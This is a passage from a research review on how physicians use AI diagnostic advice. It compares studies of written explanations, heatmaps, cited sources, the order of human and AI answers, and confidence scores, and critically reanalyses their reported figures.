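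A simpler explanation for the advantage is that the prompt for step-by-step reasoning also made GPT-4 more accurate. The published percentages and group sizes imply that, with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases and radiologists followed its correct advice about 92% of the time, which gives 74 correct diagnoses per 100 cases. With a bare diagnosis, the figures were 75% and about 89%, which gives 67. The difference of seven is as large as the whole advantage. More than half of it comes from GPT-4 being right more often, and the rest from radiologists accepting correct advice slightly more often.

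The researchers also compared the groups on cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally good in all three versions. Judging by the percentages, these were probably eight of the 20 cases. Radiologists were right 77.6% of the time without AI, 89.6% with a diagnosis alone, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. With so few cases, it could also easily miss a modest benefit.

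Their stronger reply is an analysis of all the cases that adjusts for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. There, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.5). This suggests that the reasoning helped beyond making GPT-4 more accurate. But the advantage over a bare diagnosis was less certain in an analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics (7.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.9).

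The benefit, if real, may have come from radiologists accepting more correct advice because they could see the reasons for it, rather than from explanations exposing errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a similar pattern in its experiment on AI advice. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

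### Why the list of five did worse

Radiologists were more likely to follow GPT-4's wrong first suggestion when they saw a list of possible diagnoses than when they saw a bare diagnosis, even though a list reminds the physician of alternatives. In cases where the diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was right, they followed it 63.3% of the time with the list and 25.0% with the bare diagnosis. Where both were wrong, the figures were 80.0% and 30.6%.

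Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can make other possibilities seem less worth considering. For the woman with the eye tumour, GPT-4 listed metastatic carcinoma, lymphoma, an inflammatory disease of the eye socket, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, but not melanoma. Across the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was first on the list 13 times and second three times. It was never among the last three suggestions, which gave the radiologists more to read.

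The comparison with the other formats is not entirely fair, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each. "Metastatic carcinoma" is close to the truth for a patient whose cancer has spread, and a radiologist could easily have written something similar without help. Researchers would have to present the same wrong diagnosis in every format to separate the effect of the list from the effect of more plausible mistakes.

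### Text, heatmaps or both

All three kinds of advice in that experiment were text, so it could not compare text with other explanations. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024) had made that comparison with an older system. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays and judged whether the finding the AI suggested for each one was present. The AI gave no explanation in one block of 20 X-rays, a Grad-CAM heatmap in another, a written explanation in a third, and both a heatmap and a written explanation in the fourth. The AI was right in 70% of cases. The written explanations came from a small model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, which was far less capable than current language models.

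Overall accuracy did not differ clearly between the formats. When the AI was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Text alone made them more willing to agree with the AI, which lowered their accuracy when it was wrong. They agreed with it 67.3% of the time with text alone and 63.8% on average with the other formats.

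Kayser and colleagues also asked three experienced radiologists to rate how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation can be largely correct even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, an AI might correctly describe hazy patches on both sides but wrongly conclude that the lungs are bleeding. When the AI was wrong but its explanations were comparatively accurate, participants were about ten points more likely to agree with it if they saw a text explanation than if they saw none. Checking each claim against the X-ray offers little protection here because the claims are true, so the physician also has to consider what else could cause the patches.

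Participants reacted less to the quality of text explanations than to the quality of heatmaps. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, apparently because they accepted the AI's suggestion despite the poor text. A poor heatmap made them doubt the AI, which lowered their accuracy when the AI was right but could raise it when the AI was wrong.

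The combination of text and heatmap worked best when right suggestions had good explanations and wrong ones had poor explanations. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. This benefit remained after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, although some of their other findings did not. The two formats may work as a check on each other. If the text describes a patch at the bottom of the right lung and the heatmap highlights the left shoulder, at least one is misleading.

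That benefit depends on wrong advice having visibly poor explanations. A more capable language model may describe an image accurately even when its diagnosis is wrong, leaving physicians with fewer obvious errors to alert them. A 2024 experiment cannot show how often this happens with current models.

Participants liked the version with text alone, although it led to the most mistakes when the AI's advice was wrong. In a survey afterwards, 78% ranked it first or second of the four versions, compared with 23% for heatmaps alone. They also believed the heatmap version was less accurate, although the same AI made the suggestions in both. Text took longer to use, at 42.8 seconds per X-ray compared with 36.0 seconds without an explanation.

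### How a system finds and cites sources

A citation seems to offer what a model's own argument lacks, which is evidence from somebody else. Chanda, who led the melanoma experiments, also led a study of a system called CORA that answers dermatology questions with citations. In a preprint from August 2026, Chanda and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits 72 European treatment guidelines and a dermatology textbook into short passages. It turns each passage into a list of numbers, as systems that retrieve similar images do with scans.
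2. When a question arrives, a language model plans the search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
3. The software finds the 50 passages whose lists are closest to the question's.
4. The language model judges whether these passages contain enough information. If not, it names what is missing, rewrites the question and searches again, for up to three rounds.
5. Another model ranks everything found and keeps the ten best passages.
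6. A final language model receives the question and the ten numbered passages. Its instructions are to answer from these passages alone and to list the numbers of those it used.

This process can give a model information that it never learned or learned badly. In tests without physicians, it raised GPT-5's accuracy on existing exam questions only from 92.7% to 93.0%, but raised the accuracy of a weaker model, Gemma 3, from 76.9% to 85.5%. The tests also included questions based on case reports published after the models' training, for which the system searched older case reports instead. On these questions, GPT-5 improved from 77.1% to 80.5% and Gemma 3 from 37.5% to 60.2%. These figures cover only questions for which the system classified the evidence it found as sufficient, which was fewer than half of them.

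The last step, in which the model lists the passages it used, raises the problem of faithfulness again. The model generates this list as it does the rest of its output, and nothing guarantees that the listed passages determined the answer. It may have answered from its training and then listed passages on the same subject.

### What 46 physicians did with the citations

In a study of CORA, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, many about diagnosis or treatment. The study used only questions for which CORA had classified its evidence as sufficient. Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers, generated CORA's answers. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with no written argument connecting the two. After rating whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they kept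 or changed their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together, the physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. They adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where only CORA was right (RAIR) and kept their own in 64.6% of those where only they were right (RSR).

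The published counts also show that CORA and the physician were both wrong at first in 44 decisions, and the physician never ended with the right answer in any of them. In six other decisions, physicians gave up a right answer that CORA shared. Physicians with CORA's help did worse than CORA alone, which was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%).

How the physicians responded to a disagreement depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported CORA's answer:

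| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw support in the citations accepted most of CORA's correct answers, but they also gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where CORA was wrong. When they saw no support, they rejected nearly all of its wrong answers but also most of its correct ones. Chanda and colleagues call this grounding miscalibration, meaning that the support a physician perceives does not reliably indicate whether the answer is correct.

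The physicians' judgment of the citations still had some value. In the 144 disagreements where they saw support and one side was right, CORA was right in 121 (84%), so deferring was sensible on average, even though it went badly in 15 cases. When they saw no support, CORA was right in 50 of 75 disagreements (67%), and the physicians would have done better by adopting its answer more often. These conclusions hold only if CORA is as accurate as it was on these exam questions. With a weaker system, or with patients whom the guidelines do not cover well, the same habits could do more harm.

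### How a real source can seem to support a wrong answer

One question in the study involved distinguishing two forms of rosacea, a skin disease of the face. A hypothetical case based on it shows how a genuine citation can mislead. A patient has lasting redness in the middle of the face, visible blood vessels, and crops of small bumps and pustules. The system diagnoses erythematotelangiectatic rosacea, the form in which redness and visible vessels dominate, and cites a textbook passage saying that this form causes flushing, lasting redness and visible vessels.

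The passage is real and accurate, and the patient has the lasting redness and visible vessels it describes. But the patient also has bumps and pustules, which point to the other form, papulopustular rosacea, in which the face can also be red. Because the passage does not mention the bumps and pustules that separate the two diagnoses, a physician who compares it with the patient will find that everything in it matches.

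The physician should therefore check whether the passage gives a reason to prefer this answer to the alternatives. In the invented case, a passage about papulopustular rosacea would settle the question, but a system that cites only the sources it used for its answer may never show one.

Chanda and colleagues argue that a citation on the right subject that fails to establish the answer may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verified. Their claim that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers is a little too strong, since a guideline can be out of date and an exam's answer key can be mistaken. But a newer source would help a physician who correctly read an outdated guideline, not one who overlooked the patient's pustules and needs to examine the patient again.

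### Did the citations change the physicians' minds?

Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues rated the cited passages themselves after seeing CORA's answer, so how supportive a citation seemed was not randomly assigned. A physician who had already begun to doubt her own answer may have read the passage more generously, so her change of mind could have caused the rating. Some questions may also have confused both CORA and the physician, whatever the citation contained.

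The groups were also small, with 23 decisions behind the 34.8% figure and 25 behind the 92.0%. Their confidence intervals, 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%, do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 57 points.

No physician saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show how much the citations contributed to the overall gain. Some of the gain may have come from seeing CORA's choice, and some from a second look at the question. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with a passage that supports the answer, one that only matches its subject, one that contradicts it, or no passage. If physicians gave up more correct answers when a wrong suggestion came with a passage that only matched its subject than when it came with no passage, the citation would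 have caused the difference.

The study probably made physicians read the sources more carefully than they would at work, because they had to rate every passage before continuing and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. Ordinary users seldom check sources this closely. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw one of Google's AI summaries clicked on a link to its sources. Chanda and colleagues cite another experiment, in which even randomly chosen citations raised non-experts' trust in a language model's answers. A busy physician who sees three references under an answer and opens none could be reassured in the same way.

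## How expertise changes the effect of an explanation

Readers can notice that a true statement doesn't support a diagnosis only if they know what else could explain the finding. In one experiment, an AI mistook a dysplastic nevus, an odd-looking but usually harmless mole, for melanoma. The written explanation included the observation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A dermatologist knows that dysplastic nevi can be lopsided too, so this reason alone should not convince her. Someone without medical training may see that the mole is lopsided and accept the diagnosis.

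Orson Xu of Columbia University, who led the experiment, hypothesizes that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and use their training to check what the AI adds, whereas non-experts may use the same explanation to form an opinion (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT News, 2026). If Xu is right, explanations of wrong diagnoses should mislead novices more than experts. Experts should also gain more from good explanations than from poor ones, because they can tell them apart.

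### Two experiments with skin photographs

*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared lay people, primary care physicians and medical students. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, after a December 2025 preprint called *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) covers the published article and reports the same main effects as the preprint. Peer review may have changed details that the news coverage leaves out, such as the supplementary analyses.

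| | Lay people | Physicians and medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 623 | 153 physicians, 320 students |
| Dates | March to May 2024 | June to September 2024 |
| Task | Choose between melanoma and an ordinary mole | Type up to three possible diagnoses |
| AI that made the diagnosis | ViT-B/32, an image classifier | DenseNet-121, an older image classifier |
| Wrong suggestions among 12 images | 2 | 2.5 on average |
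| Right answers without AI | 69.7% | 11.5% (physicians' first diagnosis) |

Every participant saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. One group saw nothing more, and each of the other three also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, wrote the explanations but had no part in the diagnosis. The researchers gave it the photograph and the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and told it to list reasons for that answer. The explanations therefore could not be a faithful account of how the classifier worked.

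The researchers also had some participants answer before seeing the AI's output, while others saw it from the start. Only the first group's answers can be used to measure how the advice changed a person's accuracy, so the results for each kind of output are based on roughly half of the participants.

### Lay people followed written explanations in both directions

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI, and nearly all of the gain came from recognising ordinary moles. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

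| What the AI showed | Advice right | Advice wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The gap between the two was 11.3 points wider than with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.032), but neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was statistically significant on its own.

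Written explanations helped more than the bare diagnosis overall because five out of six of the AI's suggestions were right. If people reacted in the same way to a weaker AI, written explanations would remain better until the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. At that accuracy, people would do slightly worse with either kind of advice than with none.

Lay people also seemed to have trouble recognising poor written explanations. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people gained roughly 9 to 12 points more from text than from similar images or a heatmap. When the AI was wrong, written explanations made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. These results fit the idea that novices treat a fluent explanation as evidence.

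### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

The physicians had practised for six years on average. With AI, their first-listed diagnosis was right in 33.0% of cases, up from 11.5%, and at least one of their three diagnoses was right in 59.6%, up from 16.1%.

When the AI was wrong, no kind of output changed physicians' accuracy much. Xu and colleagues, who describe expertise as a "cognitive firewall", conclude that the physicians relied on their own training.

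However, accuracy could not have fallen much, because it started at 11.5%. Each physician saw two wrong suggestions, and so had an average of 0.23 correct answers that could become wrong. The physicians who answered first had only about 20 such answers in total, or about five for each kind of output.

Lay people who saw written explanations lost about 30% of their right answers when the AI was wrong (21.1 of 69.7 percentage points), assuming they would otherwise have done as well on those images as on the rest. If physicians had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen from 11.5% to 8.0%. With an average of 19 physicians for each combination of output and order, that drop amounts to one or two answers, too few for the experiment to detect reliably.

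Accuracy also misses most of the over-reliance that could have occurred. Suppose a physician diagnoses a Lyme disease rash as ringworm. The AI suggests atopic dermatitis, a kind of eczema, and she changes her answer to that. She has adopted wrong advice, but her accuracy is zero before and after. Xu and colleagues show example images on which physicians followed the AI's mistake. To measure over-reliance, they would have to report how often physicians adopted the AI's specific wrong diagnosis.

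The large gains are another problem for the hypothesis. In at least 43% of cases, physicians left the right diagnosis off their initial list and added it after seeing the AI's output. In those cases, they cannot have been using the AI to confirm a diagnosis they already held. They may have recognised the disease once they saw its name, which would still be a use of expertise, or they may have added the AI's suggestion because they had no better idea, much as a novice would.

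These physicians were experts in medicine but not in this task. They had only a photograph, without the patient's age or history, and the researchers had chosen four main diseases that physicians diagnose less accurately on dark skin than on light skin. A low score under these conditions is a poor measure of how well they diagnose rashes at work, but it does make the experiment a weak test of how experts use explanations.

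The researchers selected images so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time, but its balanced accuracy (the average across diseases) on the four main diseases was 47.8%. In a clinic, it would give physicians wrong advice far more often.

### Did explanations help the physicians at all?

All four kinds of output made physicians more accurate. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the bare diagnosis, 21.6 with a heatmap, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with a written explanation. The difference between the bare diagnosis and the written explanation could easily be due to chance, although Zewe reports that clinicians "performed best" without an explanation. The preprint's main text gives p = 0.268 for this difference and a supplementary table gives p = 0.205, neither of which is statistically significant. The confidence interval, from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4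 points better, matches the second p-value.

If written explanations did reduce physicians' gains, they did so mainly when the AI was correct. Physicians then gained 10.0 points less with text than with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.105). When the AI was wrong, the two formats differed by 2.8 points (p = 0.649). Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were cautious about the text. That caution would be harmful if it led them to reject correct diagnoses.

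The quality of the explanations made no clear difference to physicians either. An expert who tests an explanation should do better with a good one, so this is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference of more than ten points.

Written explanations may have helped physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.494 with written explanations and 0.084 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). When the AI was wrong, confidence also matched accuracy better with written explanations than with the other kinds of output.

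DHInsights takes this to mean that physicians had a better sense of when to be confident. But the correlation appears to compare physicians with one another. If so, it shows that the more accurate physicians were more confident, not that individual physicians could tell which of their own answers were right. The low correlation without AI is also unsurprising, because when nearly everyone is nearly always wrong, accuracy varies too little to correlate strongly with confidence. Either way, the result concerns self-confidence, not trust calibration.

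### Who counts as deferential?

Medical students are a fairer comparison for the physicians than lay people are, because the students and physicians did the same task. Xu and colleagues call a participant deferential if she was right only when the AI was right. They report that physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential (p = 0.037). Participants who knew more about skin disease were also 7.3 points less likely to be deferential than those who knew less (p = 0.005).

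The trouble is that a person can meet this definition without paying any attention to the AI. Take someone who ignores it completely and sees two wrong suggestions. The chance that she gets both images wrong by herself, and so counts as deferential, depends only on her skill:

**Chance of being called deferential** = (1 − unaided accuracy)²

| Person who ignores the AI | Unaided accuracy | Chance of being called deferential |
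|---|---|---|
| Typical lay person choosing between two answers | 69.7% | 9% |
| Typical physician typing a diagnosis | 11.5% | 78% |
| Hypothetical student typing a diagnosis | 8.0% | 85% |

In this example, the student is about seven points more likely than the physician to be called deferential, although both ignore the AI. That difference is as large as the one Xu and colleagues found. The students in their study may really have deferred more, but a small gap in skill could have produced the same result.

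The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice, by 19.4 points among physicians. Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. But the definition of deferential selects people who got certain images wrong, and less skilled people get more images wrong with or without AI.

A sounder measure would use participants' initial answers. Researchers could calculate each participant's RSR and count how often they replaced a wrong initial diagnosis with the AI's. Participants would not count as deferential on either measure just because they lacked skill.

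### Seeing the AI's answer first

In the AI-first condition, participants answered with the AI's output in view, then reconsidered with it hidden. Their final accuracy differed little from that of people who had answered before seeing the AI, by 0.5 points for lay people (p = 0.650) and 2.0 points for physicians (p = 0.572).

Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that physicians record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, because more people were classified as deferential when they saw the AI's first. The largest increase among physicians was 19.0 points, when the AI gave written explanations. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the physicians, the increase was 12.1 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.150). When the AI gave only a diagnosis, the order made almost no difference.

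The preprint calls this "clear evidence" for the physician-first order, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, says clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer when the AI came first. But the supplementary analysis reports no significant difference for physicians. The order comparison also uses the flawed measure of deference, so it is a reason to study order further but doesn't prove that the AI-first order misleads physicians.

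### When all the advice is right

An earlier experiment found that explanations helped less expert physicians more. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested 222 physicians on eight chest X-rays, each with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis. Some were radiologists, and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine. The researchers labelled each suggestion as coming from an AI or from an experienced radiologist, and some X-rays carried a mark showing where the problem was. Experts had verified that all the advice was correct, so the experiment could not test whether expertise protects against mistakes.

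The analysis covers six of the eight X-rays. Marks raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042) and radiologists' accuracy by 3.4 points (p = 0.120). Only the first gain was statistically significant, but this does not establish that marks helped non-radiologists more, because the main statistical model did not test for a difference between the groups.

Radiologists also had less room to improve, since most physicians got most of the cases right. On the hardest X-ray, marks seemed to help radiologists substantially too. How much a mark helps may therefore depend on how difficult the case is for the reader, not just on her specialty. With marks, the non-radiologists did about as well as the radiologists.

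All the advice was correct, so a physician who copied it without looking at the X-ray would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the marks helped physicians see the abnormality or just made them more willing to agree. Non-radiologists rated advice with marks slightly higher, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, but were not measurably more confident in their diagnoses. Radiologists were more confident, by 0.32 points, when the researchers had labelled the advice as coming from an AI, so the way advice was presented affected experts too.

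### Specialists whom wrong advice misled

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that other studies found AI misleading medical experts. Three experiments described earlier recorded specialists' answers before and after AI advice, so we can calculate the share of right answers they lost when the AI was wrong. The figures below are net of the few cases in which a specialist switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

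| Participants and explanation | Right before wrong advice | Right afterwards | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons, heatmaps (Jin and colleagues) | 50 of 89 | 43 of 89 | 14% |
| 109 clinicians, mostly dermatologists, named features (Wies and colleagues) | 146 of 296 | 101 of 296 | 31% |
| 46 dermatology physicians, cited sources (Chanda and colleagues) | 48 of 92 | 31 of 92 | 35% |
| Lay people, written explanations (Xu and colleagues) | About 70% | About 49% | About 30% |

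Dermatologists lost about as large a share of their right answers as lay people did. The two groups saw different images, questions and explanations, so this doesn't show that they are equally easy to mislead. Specialists may also face wrong suggestions that would fool most of their colleagues. Still, the figures make it hard to claim that medical expertise generally protects people from wrong advice.

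Differences in initial accuracy explain much of the conflict with the findings on Xu's physicians. The specialists began with many right answers, so it was visible when they lost some. Primary care physicians began with almost none to lose, so we can't tell whether they were more, less or equally willing to follow wrong advice.

Expertise could still protect a physician who knows the particular problem well. The neurosurgeons were the most accurate of the three groups without AI, and they lost the smallest share of their accuracy. Three experiments are too few to establish a pattern, though, and the neurosurgeons may have faced less convincing AI mistakes. In the chest X-ray experiment with boxes and typical images, radiologists and other physicians together were right in only about a quarter of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

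Those physicians saw the advice from the start, whereas the neurosurgeons saw it only after committing to an answer. Such a difference would follow from Xu's hypothesis, since a physician can test a suggestion against her own diagnosis only if she has formed one. But no experiment has compared these groups on the same cases.

Xu and colleagues recommend adapting explanations to the user. For clinicians, they suggest a short rationale in routine cases, and similar images or conflicting features when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. Physicians would then see the most evidence when they have a reason to look for it. This would help little against false confirmation, where the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because the extra evidence would appear only when they disagree.

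## Order of decisions, confidence displays and prompts to verify

Designers can also change the procedure around an AI's explanation without changing the explanation itself. They can hide the AI's suggestion until the physician has recorded her own diagnosis, show how confident the model is, or ask her to check something before she answers. Each of these might make her more careful, but it may also take time or make good advice easier to ignore.

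### Who answers first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Suppose a radiologist reading an X-ray alone would put the chance of pneumonia at 30%. If she sees an AI's estimate of 90% first, she may start from that number, adjust it downwards and stop at 70%.

If the physician records her 30% estimate before seeing the AI's 90%, she can see that they disagree and look for the reason. If she sees the AI's estimate first, she may never notice that she would have disagreed. The hospital can't find out later either, just as the embolism study could not show which radiologists had changed their minds after an alert.

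A physician's own first answer can also become an anchor. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 findings were present. The AI averaged the results of eight neural networks, gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those scored at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw its output from the start. The other eight answered first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

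| | AI-first | Physician-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologists reported as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clear-cut findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clear-cut findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| X-rays for which the radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

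The AI alone was right about 94% of the findings. These accuracies look high because most findings were absent, so a radiologist who never reported anything would have scored 93%.

The AI-first group followed the AI a little more, whether it was right or wrong. The difference in overall agreement is fairly clear (p = 0.04), but the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Order hardly mattered for findings that needed immediate care, where the two groups reported 67% and 65% of those the AI had flagged. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%.

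Veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. That was about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. The neurosurgeons in the study by Jin and colleagues also answered first, and they switched to the AI's answer in 31% of disagreements. But they had one question per scan, while the veterinary radiologists had to go back over a form with 33 entries.

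Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption, and that people dislike reversing their decisions. The radiologists who answered first rated the AI's help with their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but the study was small enough to miss a difference of a minute.

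Recording a disagreement did not make radiologists more likely to want help with it. When they saw a finding the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time in the AI-first group and 6% in the physician-first group.

### The case for early advice

There is a good argument for showing the AI's suggestion before the physician has a hypothesis. If she decides early that a breathless patient has pneumonia, her questions and tests will mostly concern pneumonia, and she may never order the scan that would show a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs). An AI suggestion of embolism would be most useful before she settles on pneumonia.

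Early advice may also suit emergencies. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes three earlier experiments with people who were not experts in the task. One found that showing the AI's advice first saved time under pressure, with similar accuracy. In the other two, people under time pressure seemed to stay closer to whichever answer came first. When participants saw the AI's prediction first, those with less time were less likely to move far enough away from a wrong one. When participants in the other experiment answered first, those with less time were less likely to give up their own answer for the AI's.

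Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders in 70 US physicians, 39 of them residents, between December 2024 and January 2025. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The 43 in the physician-first group answered using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system.

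The system could then compare the two opinions in a table. For each possible diagnosis, the table showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, with a short critique listing the evidence for and against it. Physicians could discuss any of this with the AI before submitting their final answers. The table was optional in the AI-first group. In the physician-first group it was supposed to appear automatically, but the model left it out in 10% of cases.

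| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI (first answers of the physician-first group) | 75% | |
| Physician-first | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI-first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 90% | |

The scores cover the whole answer, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis, so they are not the percentage of correct diagnoses. The paper's summary gives 90% for the AI alone, but its results section gives 87%. Both groups did clearly better than physicians without AI, and neither did measurably worse than the AI alone.

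The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), as could the difference in time. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1.1 to 16), which supports the argument for early advice. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, though, order made no measurable difference to final accuracy.

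But GPT-4 scored higher than the physicians did alone, so anything that made them follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. A less accurate AI might have reversed the result. The researchers planted no mistakes in GPT-4's advice and did not report how often physicians followed it when it was wrong. In the physician-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after physicians saw the advice.

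The trial also could not test the main argument for early advice, that it can change what the physician looks for. The written cases already included the patient's history, examination and test results, so the physician had no more information to gather.

When physicians answered first, their answers unexpectedly influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, despite instructions to ignore them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A physician who names the diagnosis she suspects in a question to a language model runs the same risk. Designers could avoid it by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

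Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for much of the improvement, because physicians with ordinary GPT-4 gained almost nothing in an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues that used the same cases. But that comparison was not randomized, and physicians in the newer trial had more experience with such tools (8% had never used one, compared with 32% in the earlier trial). A facilitator also showed them how to paste in the whole case, so they may have done better simply because they got GPT-4's full answer. To find out whether the table helped, researchers would have to compare the same system with and without it.

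GPT-4 is now an old model. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, compared second opinions written by eight language models, and GPT-5.6-Sol did best on every measure. No physicians used the opinions to make a diagnosis, so the comparison can't show whether the order of decisions matters more or less with better models.

### What a confidence score adds

A physician who knew when the AI was likely to be wrong could follow it less in those cases, whether she saw its suggestion before or after making her own diagnosis. Confidence scores are meant to help her identify those cases. If the scores are calibrated, suggestions scored at 80% are right 80% of the time.

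Calibrated confidence scores are not necessarily useful. If an AI is right in 80% of cases and gives every suggestion a score of 80%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but never help anyone find a mistake. Suppose another AI, equally accurate, scores half its suggestions at 95% and half at 65%, and is right that often in each half. In 200 cases, it makes five mistakes among the high scores and 35 among the low ones. A physician who double-checked only the low-scoring half would review 35 of the 40 mistakes.

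Like the AI's overall accuracy, even a calibrated score can mislead her when she disagrees with the AI. Here is an invented example with 100 yes-or-no suggestions, all scored at 80%:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician agrees with the AI | 70 | 5 |
| Physician disagrees with the AI | 10 | 15 |

The AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, matching its 80% score. But in the 25 cases where the physician disagrees, it is right only 10 times, or 40%. If she applied the 80% to these cases and always deferred to the AI, she would lose 15 correct answers and gain 10.

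Scores can also be wrong for the patients at hand. Every finding the AI flagged in the veterinary study had a score of at least 60%, so if the scores had been calibrated, at least 60% of the flagged findings would have been present, but only 52% were. The researchers had deliberately chosen X-rays that experts disagreed about, and had warned the radiologists that the scores might not be true probabilities.

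The radiologists seem to have responded more to the flag than to the score. In the AI-first group, they reported 20% of the findings scored between 55% and 59%, which had no flag, and 48% of those scored between 60% and 65%, which did. In the physician-first group, the share rose from 25% to 40%. That group changed few answers after seeing the AI's output, so much of its increase probably came from the higher-scored findings being more visible. The AI-first group's increase was 13 percentage points larger, and that difference is a better guide to the flag's effect. The choice of threshold for a flag may therefore influence diagnoses more than the score does.

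Scores alone also had no clear effect in the breast ultrasound study by Rezaeian and colleagues or in the chest X-ray experiment with boxes and typical images, where the scores were random. In the veterinary study, everyone saw the scores, so the study cannot show whether they helped or how much time they took.

### Comparing the patient with typical images

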